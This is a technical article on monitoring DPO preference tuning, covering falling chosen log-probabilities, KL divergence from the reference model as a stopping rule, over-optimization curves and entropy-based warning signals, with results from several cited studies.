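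Even when the chosen log-probability rises, DPO can also raise the probability of answers outside the preference data. Jian and colleagues sampled 500 answers to 11 × 12 from their Qwen model. They used five correct answers as the chosen set and five incorrect ones as the rejected set, leaving out the model's most likely answer. DPO raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the incorrect ones, as intended, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer. If that answer is wrong, training reinforces the mistake and the chosen log-probability gives no warning.

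### Evidence that the fall is normal

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Rafailov and colleagues give a reason to expect a fall in every run. It is easiest to see in an exact identity. If p is the distribution from which the chosen answers come, then the average log-ratio of the chosen answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$$

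Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers before DPO. If that works well, the reference model's distribution is close to p, so the first term is near zero and the average is about −KL(π_ref‖π). KL(π_ref‖π) is the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's. This divergence is zero at the start and can't be negative, so the chosen reward has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference model in any direction. On this reading, the chosen reward measures how far the policy has moved, whether or not the move did any damage.

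Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates on the Reddit summaries against the reward of the chosen responses in held-out pairs. As the reward dropped, the win rate first rose and then fell. They conclude that some decline in the reward is necessary for improvement.

The argument is weaker when other models wrote the chosen answers and the developer skipped fine-tuning on them. In that case KL(p‖π_ref) is large, so the chosen reward can rise. Experiments show that DPO does not always lower the chosen answer's likelihood, although *MaPPO* (2025) describes the argument as showing that it inevitably does. When Mouiche and Bahi trained LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, the log-probability of the chosen answers rose by 1.1 nats.

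Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, reach a similar expectation with a different argument. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a flawed version of the RLHF objective, one that penalizes drift only on the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset is at least as good as those in it, any policy that is optimal for the flawed objective gives each answer in the dataset at most 1/e, or 37%, of its original probability. The chosen answer's log-probability then falls by at least one nat. This condition is likely to hold when the dataset has two answers per prompt.

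Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest experiment on this point in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained the 7- and 35-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's instruction-tuned Command R with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, trying six values of each method's main setting, such as β for DPO. One dataset was UltraFeedback, with 62,600 training pairs and 647 evaluation pairs, and the other was a private collection of more than 100,000 pairs covering multilingual chat, code, safety and tool use. Every run made at most one pass through the data in batches of 32, with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 1 × 10⁻⁵.

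Every 50 steps, Shi and colleagues measured the chosen log-probability on the evaluation pairs, averaged per token and without subtracting the reference model's. They also had the models answer 433 prompts, which included coding, reasoning and requests for a particular length. A private reward model, then the best on a standard leaderboard, scored these answers and those of five competing models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. To get a win probability, they applied the function σ to the difference between a model's score and a competitor's.

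The highest win probabilities appeared at intermediate chosen log-probabilities. Maximizing the chosen log-probability while minimizing the rejected one did not produce the best model. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, a curve with one bend fitted the points better than a straight line, with an error about 24% smaller for the 7B model and 26% smaller for the 35B. These percentages slightly overstate the curve's advantage, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as a line and checkpoints from the same run are not independent. The pattern also held against the other four competitors. The log-probability was not just a proxy for answer length, since the correlation between the two was weak and statistically insignificant in both models.

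Shi and colleagues think a slightly lower chosen log-probability helps because it makes the answers more varied. Within each method, the runs with lower chosen log-probability used a wider range of words and phrases. Beyond some point, the variety starts to include irrelevant or nonsensical words. They use entropy and top-token probability to locate that point, not the log-probability.

### Evidence that the fall is a warning

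Tang (2026) reports the opposite case in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, after training Qwen3.5-9B to handle customer service requests in tau2-bench. In this test, the agent talks to a simulated customer and calls tools to look up or change records, and it is scored on whether it reaches the right result. The 375 tasks cover airlines (50), retail (114), telecom (114) and banking (97).

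Tang built 161 preference pairs from the agent's own attempts. Each pair comes from the point where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task diverged. The successful attempt's action is the chosen answer, and the failed attempt's action is the rejected one. Tang then trained LoRA adapters (small add-on weights) in 16 configurations, with four values of β from 0.05 to 0.20, three learning rates from 2×10⁻⁶ to 8×10⁻⁶, and 60 to 200 steps, but did not test every combination. Tang gives figures for three of the 16 configurations.

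| | Deployed run | Longer run | Longer run, higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate (millionths) | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Steps | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Chosen reward | +0.03 | −0.28 | −1.16 |
| Margin | 2.83 | 3.93 | 5.05 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Effect on the agent | better at airline, retail and banking | banking score fell to 0.01 | severe forgetting in airline and retail |

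The deployed run raised the average score from 0.338 to 0.355. The airline score rose from 0.667 to 0.713, retail from 0.289 to 0.319 and banking from 0.058 to 0.072. Across all 16 configurations, Tang found that the sign of the chosen reward indicated a good checkpoint better than margin or accuracy did. The agent improved when the chosen reward stayed positive during training and showed severe forgetting when it turned negative.

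This is a useful lead, but the evidence is thin. The banking score was already very low, so its collapse amounts to about five or six tasks out of 97. Tang used one model and reports no error bars. The chosen reward also fell as training became longer or more aggressive, so it may simply reflect training intensity. In the three published runs, the margin separates good from bad just as well if the developer treats a wide margin as a bad sign, but accuracy does not separate them.

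The chosen reward also can't be used to detect a mismatch between training and use when the trainer computes it on the training prompts. An earlier version of Tang's adapter, trained without the planning instructions that the deployed agent received, lowered the average score from 0.349 to 0.296.

Results on math problems provide some support for the warning. Jian and colleagues tested models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. SFT raised the accuracy of their small Qwen model from 36.3% to 44.3%, but DPO then lowered it to 35.4%, below where it started. DPO lowered the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model by only 0.9 points. Jian and colleagues attribute the losses to DPO's instability and its lack of protection for the chosen answer, but we can't confirm that explanation from the scores alone.

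### When a fall should cause concern

The type of task accounts for much of the disagreement. A chat model can phrase a good reply in thousands of ways, so the chosen text can become less likely while the replies stay good. An agent that has to cancel a particular booking has few alternatives to the right tool call, and most of them are wrong, so a fall in that call's probability is more likely to signal a problem.

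The best evidence for this comes from the Command R experiments, because Shi and colleagues tested the same models on both open-ended prompts and factual questions from NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA. Scores on the factual questions improved as the chosen log-probability rose, while scores on the open-ended prompts were best in the middle of the range. A developer who trains on mixed data should therefore plot the chosen log-probability separately for each kind of task. If a few hundred tool calls are averaged with many thousands of chat replies, a fall in the log-probability of the tool calls could go unnoticed.

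Developers who compare runs with different answer lengths should also use the loss per token. The log-probability of Zephyr's chosen answers fell by 45.6 nats in a run that ended well. If Tang's rewards include the factor β, as TRL's do, the log-probability of the chosen actions in the two bad runs fell by only 1.4 and 7.7 nats. But a loss of 45.6 nats over a 300-token reply is 0.15 per token, while a loss of 7.7 nats over a 30-token tool call is 0.26 per token.

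The expected change in chosen log-probability and the risk of squeezing both depend on where the pairs came from. If the developer has just fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers, the identity above predicts a fall, so a fall means little unless it is large. If other models wrote the pairs, a rise is possible, but the rejected answers are more likely to be ones the policy would hardly ever write, which makes squeezing worse. The size of the fall also varies by model. On the Anthropic pairs, Mouiche and Bahi saw a fall of 11.9 nats in Pythia-410M, 6.2 in Qwen1.5-7B and almost none in LLaMA-7B, so no single threshold could suit all three.

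None of these studies varied how fast the log-probability fell separately from the amount of training. Tang's two runs with the same β and learning rate show that 50 extra steps can take the chosen reward from just above zero to clearly below it and ruin performance in a domain, so it makes sense to save checkpoints often. A sudden steepening is a good reason to run extra tests, but no experiment here shows that it predicts damage better than the size of the fall does.

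A more direct check is to use teacher forcing on held-out chosen answers and list the tokens whose probability has grown most since the start of training, as Razin and colleagues did for single words. The developer can ignore the fall if "yes" is replacing "Yes", but the run needs attention if "Yes" is replacing "No", regardless of its curves.

### Does holding the number up improve the answers?

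The simplest remedy adds a second term to the loss that rewards the model for making the chosen answer more likely, as SFT does. The developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron used such a term. In the formulas above, it increases the weight on the chosen answer's gradient. In the earlier example, with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an overlap of 5, suppose the chosen gradient counts one and a half times as much as the rejected one. The chosen answer's log-probability then changes by 6 − 5 = +1 and the rejected one's by 7.5 − 9 = −1.5. If the chosen gradient counts twice as much, the changes are +3 and +1, so the rejected answer also becomes more likely. The term's weight needs tuning, and a strong term can partly defeat the purpose of preference tuning.

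DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the chosen answer is less likely than it was under the reference model. In a toy problem in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), ordinary DPO drove the probabilities of both answers to zero, while DPO-Positive kept the chosen answer's probability from falling but didn't raise it. DPO with an added likelihood term behaved as intended, as did the paper's proposed method, which limits the influence of the rejected answer. But when Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries, the chosen answers became steadily more likely under DPO-Positive, as they did under losses with a likelihood term.

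Many newer methods weaken the push on the rejected answer instead. Mouiche and Bahi's Gate-DPO does this separately for each pair. It computes the typical per-token probability of the rejected answer and reduces that answer's weight in the loss once the probability falls below about 10%. A variant uses the answer's least likely tokens instead. The table compares this variant with other methods on Pythia-410M, with values in nats.

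| Method | What it changes | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | SFT on rejected answers too | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | weaker push on all rejected answers | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | aims for a fixed gap | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | ties rewards to a fixed target | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | weaker push on unlikely rejected answers | +1.3 | −3.9 |

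The last three methods largely solve the problem with the log-probabilities, but their margin is 8 or 9 nats instead of 14. Other proposals change different parts of the process. *MaPPO* uses prior knowledge to push the rejected answer down less strongly. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and proposes an optimizer that avoids them. SquaredPO, from Pipano and colleagues, divides β by the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, separately for each answer. As the chosen answer becomes less likely, its effective β grows, which resists a further fall.

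It is much less clear whether the models then write better answers. Shi and colleagues added a likelihood term to DPO, testing four strengths at three values of β. The term barely changed the win probability when it barely changed the chosen log-probability, and when it raised the log-probability, it could push it past the best range and make the model worse. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes. They say SquaredPO resists displacement and over-optimization, but claim only that it performs "competitively" with DPO.

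Mouiche and Bahi report that the gated versions won all 32 comparisons judged by two GPT models, with win rates from 52% to 69%. Each comparison used only 30 prompts, so many of these results could be due to chance, and the comparisons are not independent. Half of them involve LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, where ordinary DPO had already made the chosen answers more likely. If gating helps there too, it can't work only by stopping the chosen log-probability from falling.

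The results for extended SFT support the same conclusion. Ren proposes it as a simple and effective way to reduce squeezing. In the table, unrelated answers lose less log-probability with it than under plain DPO, but chosen answers fall just as far. A remedy can apparently help without changing how far the chosen log-probability falls.

The largest gain was in mathematics. On GSM8K, Jian and colleagues' method brought the small Qwen model to 49.3%, compared with 44.3% after SFT alone and 35.4% after DPO. The Llama model reached 54.4%, compared with 50.5% after SFT and 49.6% after DPO. But the method continues SFT on good solutions during preference tuning and penalizes the model when the rejected answer's gradient has a larger norm than the chosen one's. The extra training on correct solutions could explain much of the improvement.

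A likelihood term is therefore a reasonable choice for mathematics, tool calls and other tasks where the chosen answer is nearly the only right one. For open-ended chat, the Command R results don't support pushing the chosen log-probability as high as possible. Adding the term also makes the chosen log-probability less useful as a warning, because the loss raises it directly and it can stay high while answers outside the dataset get worse.

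## Can distance from the starting model show when to stop?

Distance from the starting model can show when to stop only if earlier runs of the same kind have shown how far the model can move before its answers get worse. The usual measure is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. It depends on what the policy currently writes, unlike the loss, the margin and the chosen log-probability.

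In the earlier example with three possible answers, the healthy and damaged runs had the same margin and loss, but the healthy run's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.29 nats and the damaged run's was 1.18 nats.

### Measuring the distance

The KL divergence can be estimated by sampling the policy's answers to a few hundred held-out prompts, scoring them under both the policy and the starting model with teacher forcing, and averaging the log-ratio log(π/π_ref). The answers should be sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the policy's distribution unmodified, because the lower temperatures common in deployment favor likely tokens and distort the average. In the Reddit experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used 256 prompts at temperature 1.

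This average approaches the true value with enough samples, but it is noisy and can even be negative, which a true KL divergence never is. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) measured the noise on a GPT-2 model they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. They used 512 prompts and 4,000 continuations of each. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of three estimators, in nats.

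| Estimator | 1 sample per prompt | 10 samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of log-ratios | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Exact divergence at each token | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |
| Schulman's estimator | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |

If these figures are averages over all 512 prompts, a spread of 0.16 implies a spread of about 3.6 nats for a single answer. An estimate from ten prompts would then typically be off by more than a nat.

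The second estimator compares the two models' full next-token distributions at every position of the sampled answer and adds up the exact divergences. It can't go negative, and it reduces the noise about as much as doubling the number of samples would. It adds little computation because both models already compute those distributions when they score the answer.

Schulman's estimator, which is popular in reinforcement learning, adds π_ref/π − 1 to each log-ratio so that no term is negative. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes it as having lower variance than the plain average, yet it did worst here. If the policy writes an answer that the reference model was e^5 times as likely to write, that answer adds −5 to the plain estimator's sum and +142 to Schulman's, so one such answer can outweigh hundreds of others. The correction is only safe while the two models assign similar probabilities,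 which they may not do over a whole answer.

A developer can get a rougher estimate without generating any text. If the reference model was fine-tuned on the chosen answers, the average fall in their log-probability during preference tuning approximates the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). TRL users can calculate this by dividing the average chosen reward on held-out pairs by β and reversing the sign. If run A's chosen reward of −1.5 were typical, the estimate would be 15 nats at β = 0.1. Bias is a bigger problem than sampling noise, because scoring thousands of pairs to reduce the noise takes little compute. The estimate can be far too low, or even negative, when other models wrote the chosen answers, and a likelihood term in the loss also lowers it.

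The forward divergence also rises only slightly when the policy produces new kinds of bad output. Suppose a policy starts to write one string of gibberish 10% of the time, a string to which the reference model gave a probability of e^−100, and otherwise behaves as before. The forward divergence is only about 0.11 nats, because it averages over answers the reference model would write. The reverse divergence, which averages over the policy's own answers, is about 9.7 nats.

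In principle, a program could use the reference model's answers to estimate the reverse divergence, weighting each answer by π/π_ref. But *A Comedy of Estimators* warns that such weights have high variance over long sequences. The chosen answer in run A would get a weight of e^−15 and add almost nothing to the estimate, while a few answers with large weights would dominate it.

KL divergence adds up over tokens, so a total of 30 nats averages 0.1 per token in a 300-token answer and 0.6 in a 50-token summary. The total grows if the policy writes longer answers, while the per-token average can fall if the extra tokens are padding that adds little divergence. Logging both figures with the mean answer length makes these effects visible. The curve discussed below uses the total per answer.

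### Why β doesn't set the distance

In DPO, β only scales the log-ratios of answers in a fixed dataset, because there is no separate KL penalty for it to multiply. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain what β does by expanding the loss around the starting point. Write ρ for the gap between the two log-ratios, Δ_c − Δ_r. For DPO, the loss on one pair is then approximately

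$$\mathcal{L} \approx 0.693 - \frac{\beta}{2}\rho + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\rho^2$$

The middle term widens the gap and the last term limits it. When the current policy generates both answers, the gradient of the last term is on average proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence, so the term acts as a KL penalty. In an offline run, the answers stay the same while the policy changes, so this relationship holds only near the start. Nguyen and colleagues checked this on a toy problem with four possible answers. The two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction at high β, but they diverged and could even oppose each other at low β, where the best policy is further from the reference model.

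Policies that fully minimize the loss can still differ in their distance from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give an example in which two pairs rank the same two answers in opposite orders. The loss is at its minimum whenever the two answers' log-ratios are equal. With the starting probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 used earlier, the policy could split nearly all its probability between those two answers and be 0.22 nats away, or give nearly all of it to the third answer and be about 1.6 nats away.

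In practice, β strongly affects how far a run drifts, with smaller values allowing more drift. But in the Reddit experiments, the KL divergence also kept rising for almost the whole pass at any given β, and the smallest model drifted much further than the larger ones at the same settings. A developer therefore can't infer the distance from β and has to measure it.

### The over-optimization curve

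The best-known formula relating distance to quality comes from reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, then trained GPT-3 policies to score well on the smaller models and used the large one to evaluate the results. Scores from the smaller models kept rising, while scores from the large model rose and then fell.

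The formula that fitted the large model's score best was

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

R is the gain over the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Gao and colleagues, and later Rafailov and colleagues, write them as α and β, but their β is unrelated to DPO's β. The square root makes d behave like an ordinary distance. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trial and note that it probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope approaches infinity.

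The peak is where the slope is zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\,a/b - 1}$$

If a/b is 3, then d* = e² ≈ 7.4 and the KL divergence at the peak is e⁴ ≈ 55 nats. The ratio of 3 is hypothetical. The table follows the curve past its peak, with the gain in units of b.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 7.0 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 7.4 |
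| 10 | 100 | 7.0 |
| 15 | 225 | 4.4 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |

The curve of gain against distance from the starting model is flat near its peak. Anywhere between 25 and 100 nats, the model keeps about 94% of the best possible gain, so a developer who knows the curve doesn't need to stop at exactly the right step.

Not knowing the curve does much more harm, because the peak is very sensitive to a/b. At a ratio of 2.5 the peak is at 20 nats, and at 3.5 it is at 148. If a developer stops at 148 nats when the true ratio is 2.5, the formula gives a gain of exactly zero. Fitting a and b to the first few checkpoints and extrapolating would therefore be risky.

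### Win rates in offline runs

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the same formula to their offline runs, using GPT-4 win rates in place of the large reward model's score. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence. But a parabola in d did about equally well, so the results support a rise and fall in win rate without establishing this exact shape. Each win rate comes from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points and makes any peak hard to locate precisely.

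As distance from the starting model grew, the win rate rose and then fell for DPO, IPO and SLiC. Runs with a small β, which constrains that distance only loosely, reached their best win rate after about 25% of a single pass through the data, then got worse as the KL divergence climbed. With 92,000 pairs in batches of 128, a quarter of a pass is about 180 steps, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. A developer who saved a checkpoint only at the end of the pass would have missed the best model.

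Models trained with IPO declined less. They generally ended closer to the reference model at the same settings, and the largest showed little or no decline. This fits the purpose of IPO's fixed target for the gap.

The model with 1 billion parameters reached much higher KL divergences than the larger ones, had low win rates and began to over-optimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimization. In earlier work on reinforcement learning, by contrast, Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The difference is likely because they kept the reward model the same while changing the policy. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy also means a weaker reward model, and Gao and colleagues did find that smaller reward models made the later decline steeper.

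Newer work confirms that win rate rises and then falls as KL divergence grows. Rafailov and colleagues had already seen this with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's preference data, and *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as common across direct alignment methods. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on the Anthropic data with GPT-5.2 as the judge. DPO's win rate against the SFT model peaked and then fell as the KL divergence grew, even though its accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving.

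But the decline isn't always large. In the DPO run that He and colleagues used for their cost comparison, the win rate peaked at 84.7% and ended at 84.4%. With about 1,000 test prompts, the standard error is over one point, so continuing to the end did no measurable harm. Not every method shows a decline over the range tested, either. In a reinforcement learning run on the same data, reward and win rate both rose throughout, though DPO had higher win rates at small, comparable distances.

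The timing of the peak also varies. The best Zephyr model was trained for three passes through the data, whereas the loosely constrained Reddit runs peaked within a quarter of one pass, so stopping that early is not a general rule.

### Using KL divergence as a stopping rule

A developer first needs a pilot run with the same model, loss and kind of data. The pilot should continue well past the expected peak in win rate, with frequent checkpoints, and a judge should compare each checkpoint's answers with the SFT model's. This shows the KL divergence at which the win rate peaks. The measurement is mainly useful for later runs, such as monthly retraining of the same model on new pairs, because the judge has already identified the best checkpoint in the pilot. Later runs can stop at that KL divergence without a judge for every checkpoint. On the illustrative curve, stopping at half the peak's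 KL divergence loses only about 5% of the gain, so it makes sense to stop early if the pilot's result is uncertain.

The distance found this way for one method doesn't apply to another. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning produced far more of it than picking the best of several sampled answers. Results from He and colleagues show the same problem within preference tuning. All three models in the table started from the same SFT model and trained on the same preference data, and GPT-5.2 compared their answers with the SFT model's.

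| Method | KL divergence from the SFT model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.9 | 84.9% |
| Ultra-DPO | 46.8 | 87.8% |
| DPO plus one round of DICE | 61.6 | 82.9% |

Ultra-DPO also trains on answers that the policy writes during the run, scored by the policy's implicit rewards. DICE uses implicit rewards to rank the model's answers after DPO, then runs DPO again on the new pairs. Some of the gaps in win rate are small enough to be due to chance. Even so, a limit of 20 nats based on the DPO run would have stopped Ultra-DPO long before it reached the highest score in the table.

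A better policy and a worse one can also be the same distance from the starting model. In the three-answer example, a policy that always gives the good answer and one that always gives the bad answer are both 0.92 nats from the start. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities changed, regardless of which answers are better.

A harmful change that affects few prompts can go unnoticed in the average KL divergence. Suppose a model's first word decides whether it refuses a dangerous request, and training cuts the chance of refusal from 99% to 1% without changing how the model continues after either word. The KL divergence on that prompt is about 4.5 nats. If such requests make up 1% of the test prompts, they raise the average by 0.045 nats, too little to notice in a total of 20 or 50. Measuring the divergence separately for each kind of prompt makes such a change easier to see, but only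 a test of the answers can show whether it is harmful.

### When each round resets the reference

Many teams do preference tuning in rounds. After each round, the trained model generates new answers, a judge labels them, and the next run begins. If that run uses the latest model as its reference, its logged KL divergence restarts from zero and no longer shows how far the model has moved from the original SFT model.

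Gao and colleagues suggest estimating the total by assuming that d, the square root of the KL divergence, adds up across rounds. If the logged divergence is 4 nats in each of five rounds, the total d is 5 × 2 = 10, which corresponds to 100 nats. Adding the logged divergences would give only 20. The assumption fits rounds that push the model in the same direction, but it overstates the total if they push in different directions.

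A large total distance isn't necessarily bad. If fresh feedback makes every round as informative as the first, the formula for k rounds becomes R = d(a − b log(d/k)), and the peak moves to k times its original distance. This requires labels to stay reliable as the model changes. When the model supplies its own labels or scoring rules, errors can build up from round to round. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a multi-round reinforcement learning experiment of this kind in which the logged KL divergence shrank from round to round even as task scores collapsed.

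The remedy is to keep the original SFT model and measure every round's final checkpoint against it on the same prompts. This adds little overhead because the original has to be loaded only for that measurement. TR-DPO, a DPO variant that updates the reference model during training, can hide drift in the same way within a single run, so it needs the same fixed baseline.

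## Do entropy and top-token probability warn sooner?

Entropy and top-token probability seem to reverse direction at about the time the answers start getting worse, not well before. They could still warn a developer earlier than a judge would, because a program can compute both on held-out text without generating anything. They may also need less calibration than the KL divergence, because a reversal in entropy is visible within a single run. But the evidence for this reversal comes mainly from one study, which did not test it as a stopping rule.

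### Computing the two signals

Shi and colleagues proposed both signals after tracking them in their Command R runs. Both use only the ten most likely next tokens at each position. The top-10 mass is the total probability of these tokens. The entropy calculation first divides each token's probability by that total, so that the ten probabilities add up to one. Otherwise, a fall in the mass would change the entropy too.

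Absolute entropy values aren't comparable between programs. Shi and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, so ten equally likely tokens should give an entropy of 3.32 bits (2.30 nats), but they state in a footnote that the maximum is 1. So a developer should compare a run's entropy only with earlier readings from the same run.

The table shows why a developer needs both signals. It uses a five-token vocabulary and the top three tokens instead of the top ten.

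| | Start | Narrowing | Flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Top-3 mass | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Entropy over the top three (nats) | 0.96 | 0.34 | 1.09 |

An alarm for falling top-token probability would miss narrowing, which raises that probability, and an alarm for falling entropy would miss flattening. The 2025 paper *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* scored generated passages on how closely they resembled human writing and found lower quality when entropy was either too high or too low.

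### What happened in the Command R runs

In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy rose and then fell. Shi and colleagues explain this by following the tokens of the chosen answers, which start out more likely than the other tokens in the top ten. As training makes the chosen tokens less likely, the probabilities become more even and entropy rises. Once the other tokens are more likely than the chosen ones, the probabilities become uneven again and entropy falls.

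Suppose only two tokens have any probability. When the chosen answer's token is at 0.8 and the other is at 0.2, the entropy is 0.50 nats. It peaks at 0.69 nats when both are at 0.5, then returns to 0.50 when the chosen answer's token has dropped to 0.2 and the other has risen to 0.8.

The variety of wording across the model's answers to different prompts kept growing after entropy had started to fall, so a developer who tracked only that variety would have seen nothing wrong.

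In the hinge-loss runs, by contrast, entropy over the top ten tokens kept rising while their total probability fell, so the models sampled more tokens from the long tail of unlikely ones. The text became more random, and Shi and colleagues warn that such a flat distribution can make a model switch languages mid-answer.

They suggest that the losses' different regularization could explain the contrast. Another possible cause is that their hinge loss averages log-probabilities over an answer's tokens, while their DPO and IPO losses add them up. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with SimPO, which also averages, probability spread deep into the vocabulary and the samples turned into strings of unrelated words. They estimate that SimPO keeps widening the gap between the two answers until it reaches about 2.4 nats per token, compared with 0.3 for ordinary DPO. Another averaging loss caused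 similar damage at settings where the gap was about 0.5 and 5 nats. The Command R hinge loss stops widening the gap at 1 nat per token, within that range. The comparison is only suggestive, because Li and colleagues started from a base model and Shi and colleagues from instruction-tuned ones.

### Does the turn come before the loss of quality?

Shi and colleagues report that the turning points of entropy and win probability "often coincide" in DPO and IPO runs, but they don't say how often, or by how many steps one leads the other. With the 35-billion-parameter model and their private dataset, entropy dropped clearly after 500 steps in one DPO setting and one IPO setting, and win probability declined with it. This is evidence that the two move together, but it doesn't show that entropy moves first.

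A signal that changes direction at the same time as quality can still be useful. The peak in win rate can be identified only after later checkpoints score lower, and each score is based on a few hundred noisy judgments. Average entropy over 647 held-out answers would cover many thousands of token positions, so a change in its direction should be easier to distinguish from noise.

A developer still needs several readings to confirm a turn. If they measure every 50 steps and wait for three falls in a row, the alarm comes 150 steps after the peak. A full pass through UltraFeedback takes about 1,960 steps at the batch size Shi and colleagues used. If quality is as flat around its peak as in the over-optimization curve in the previous section, the model loses little quality during the delay.

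### Stopping at a threshold

Shi and colleagues propose stopping a run once entropy falls below a threshold. They give no value for the threshold and didn't test the rule on new runs. They call the signals reliable, but they found them by looking at completed training curves, mostly from the same experiments they offer as support.

Other researchers can't fully check the result either. The 7-billion-parameter model, the reward model used as the judge and the 433 prompts are private. The larger Command R model and UltraFeedback are public, so an outside team could repeat that part of the experiment with a different judge.

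A fixed entropy threshold also fits poorly with their explanation of the reversal. In the two-token example, entropy is the same whether the chosen token's probability is 0.8 or 0.2. Stopping the run when entropy is below 0.6 nats would end it at the first step, while a threshold of 0.4 would let it continue until the chosen token's probability had fallen to about 0.14.

It makes more sense to measure how far entropy has dropped from its highest value in the run. A rule based on that drop could still stop a run too early. In the 7-billion-parameter runs on the private dataset, entropy fell and later began to rise, and win probability improved as it rose. No rule based on falling entropy would have stopped the hinge runs, which need a separate limit on the loss of top-10 mass. Some prompts, such as a request for a random number between 0 and 10, call for a flat distribution, so low top-10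 mass or high entropy is not always a fault.

### Evidence from open models

Later work on open models supports parts of this account, but none of the studies below repeats the experiment by tracking entropy, top-token probability and win rate through an ordinary DPO run.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Differential Information* that DPO on instruction data spreads a model's probability more evenly, which fits the early rise in entropy. To test whether the spreading helps, they trained Mistral-7B on two datasets, using ordinary DPO and a variant that concentrates probability. The variant scored lowest on WildBench, a test of open-ended requests, after training on either dataset. On Arena-Hard, another such test, it won 24.0% of comparisons after training on one dataset, compared with 25.4% to 30.0% for DPO. After training on the other dataset, it won 19.6%, which was within DPO's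 range. The variant did better than DPO on questions that require knowledge.

Falling entropy may therefore accompany improvement on factual tasks. Entropy, like the chosen log-probability, is worth plotting separately for each kind of task. Won and colleagues estimated entropy over whole answers, and for the change in the policy rather than the policy itself, so their results don't test the reversal directly.

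Low entropy after DPO doesn't always mean that a model is damaged. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured Zephyr's entropy over the ten most likely tokens at each stage of training, using 200 questions, and found that DPO reduced it by 34%, to 0.776 nats. Zephyr was still a good chat model. The paper took only one reading per stage, so we can't tell whether entropy rose before it fell.

Those readings come from the model's own answers, and they depend heavily on which text is used. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token on its own chat answers and 1.74 on ordinary web text. If a developer measures entropy on fresh samples at each checkpoint, the text changes along with the model. Using the same held-out answers throughout avoids this. Shi and colleagues describe their entropy as a property of the model's outputs but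 explain it through the tokens of the chosen answers, so a replication should measure entropy on both.

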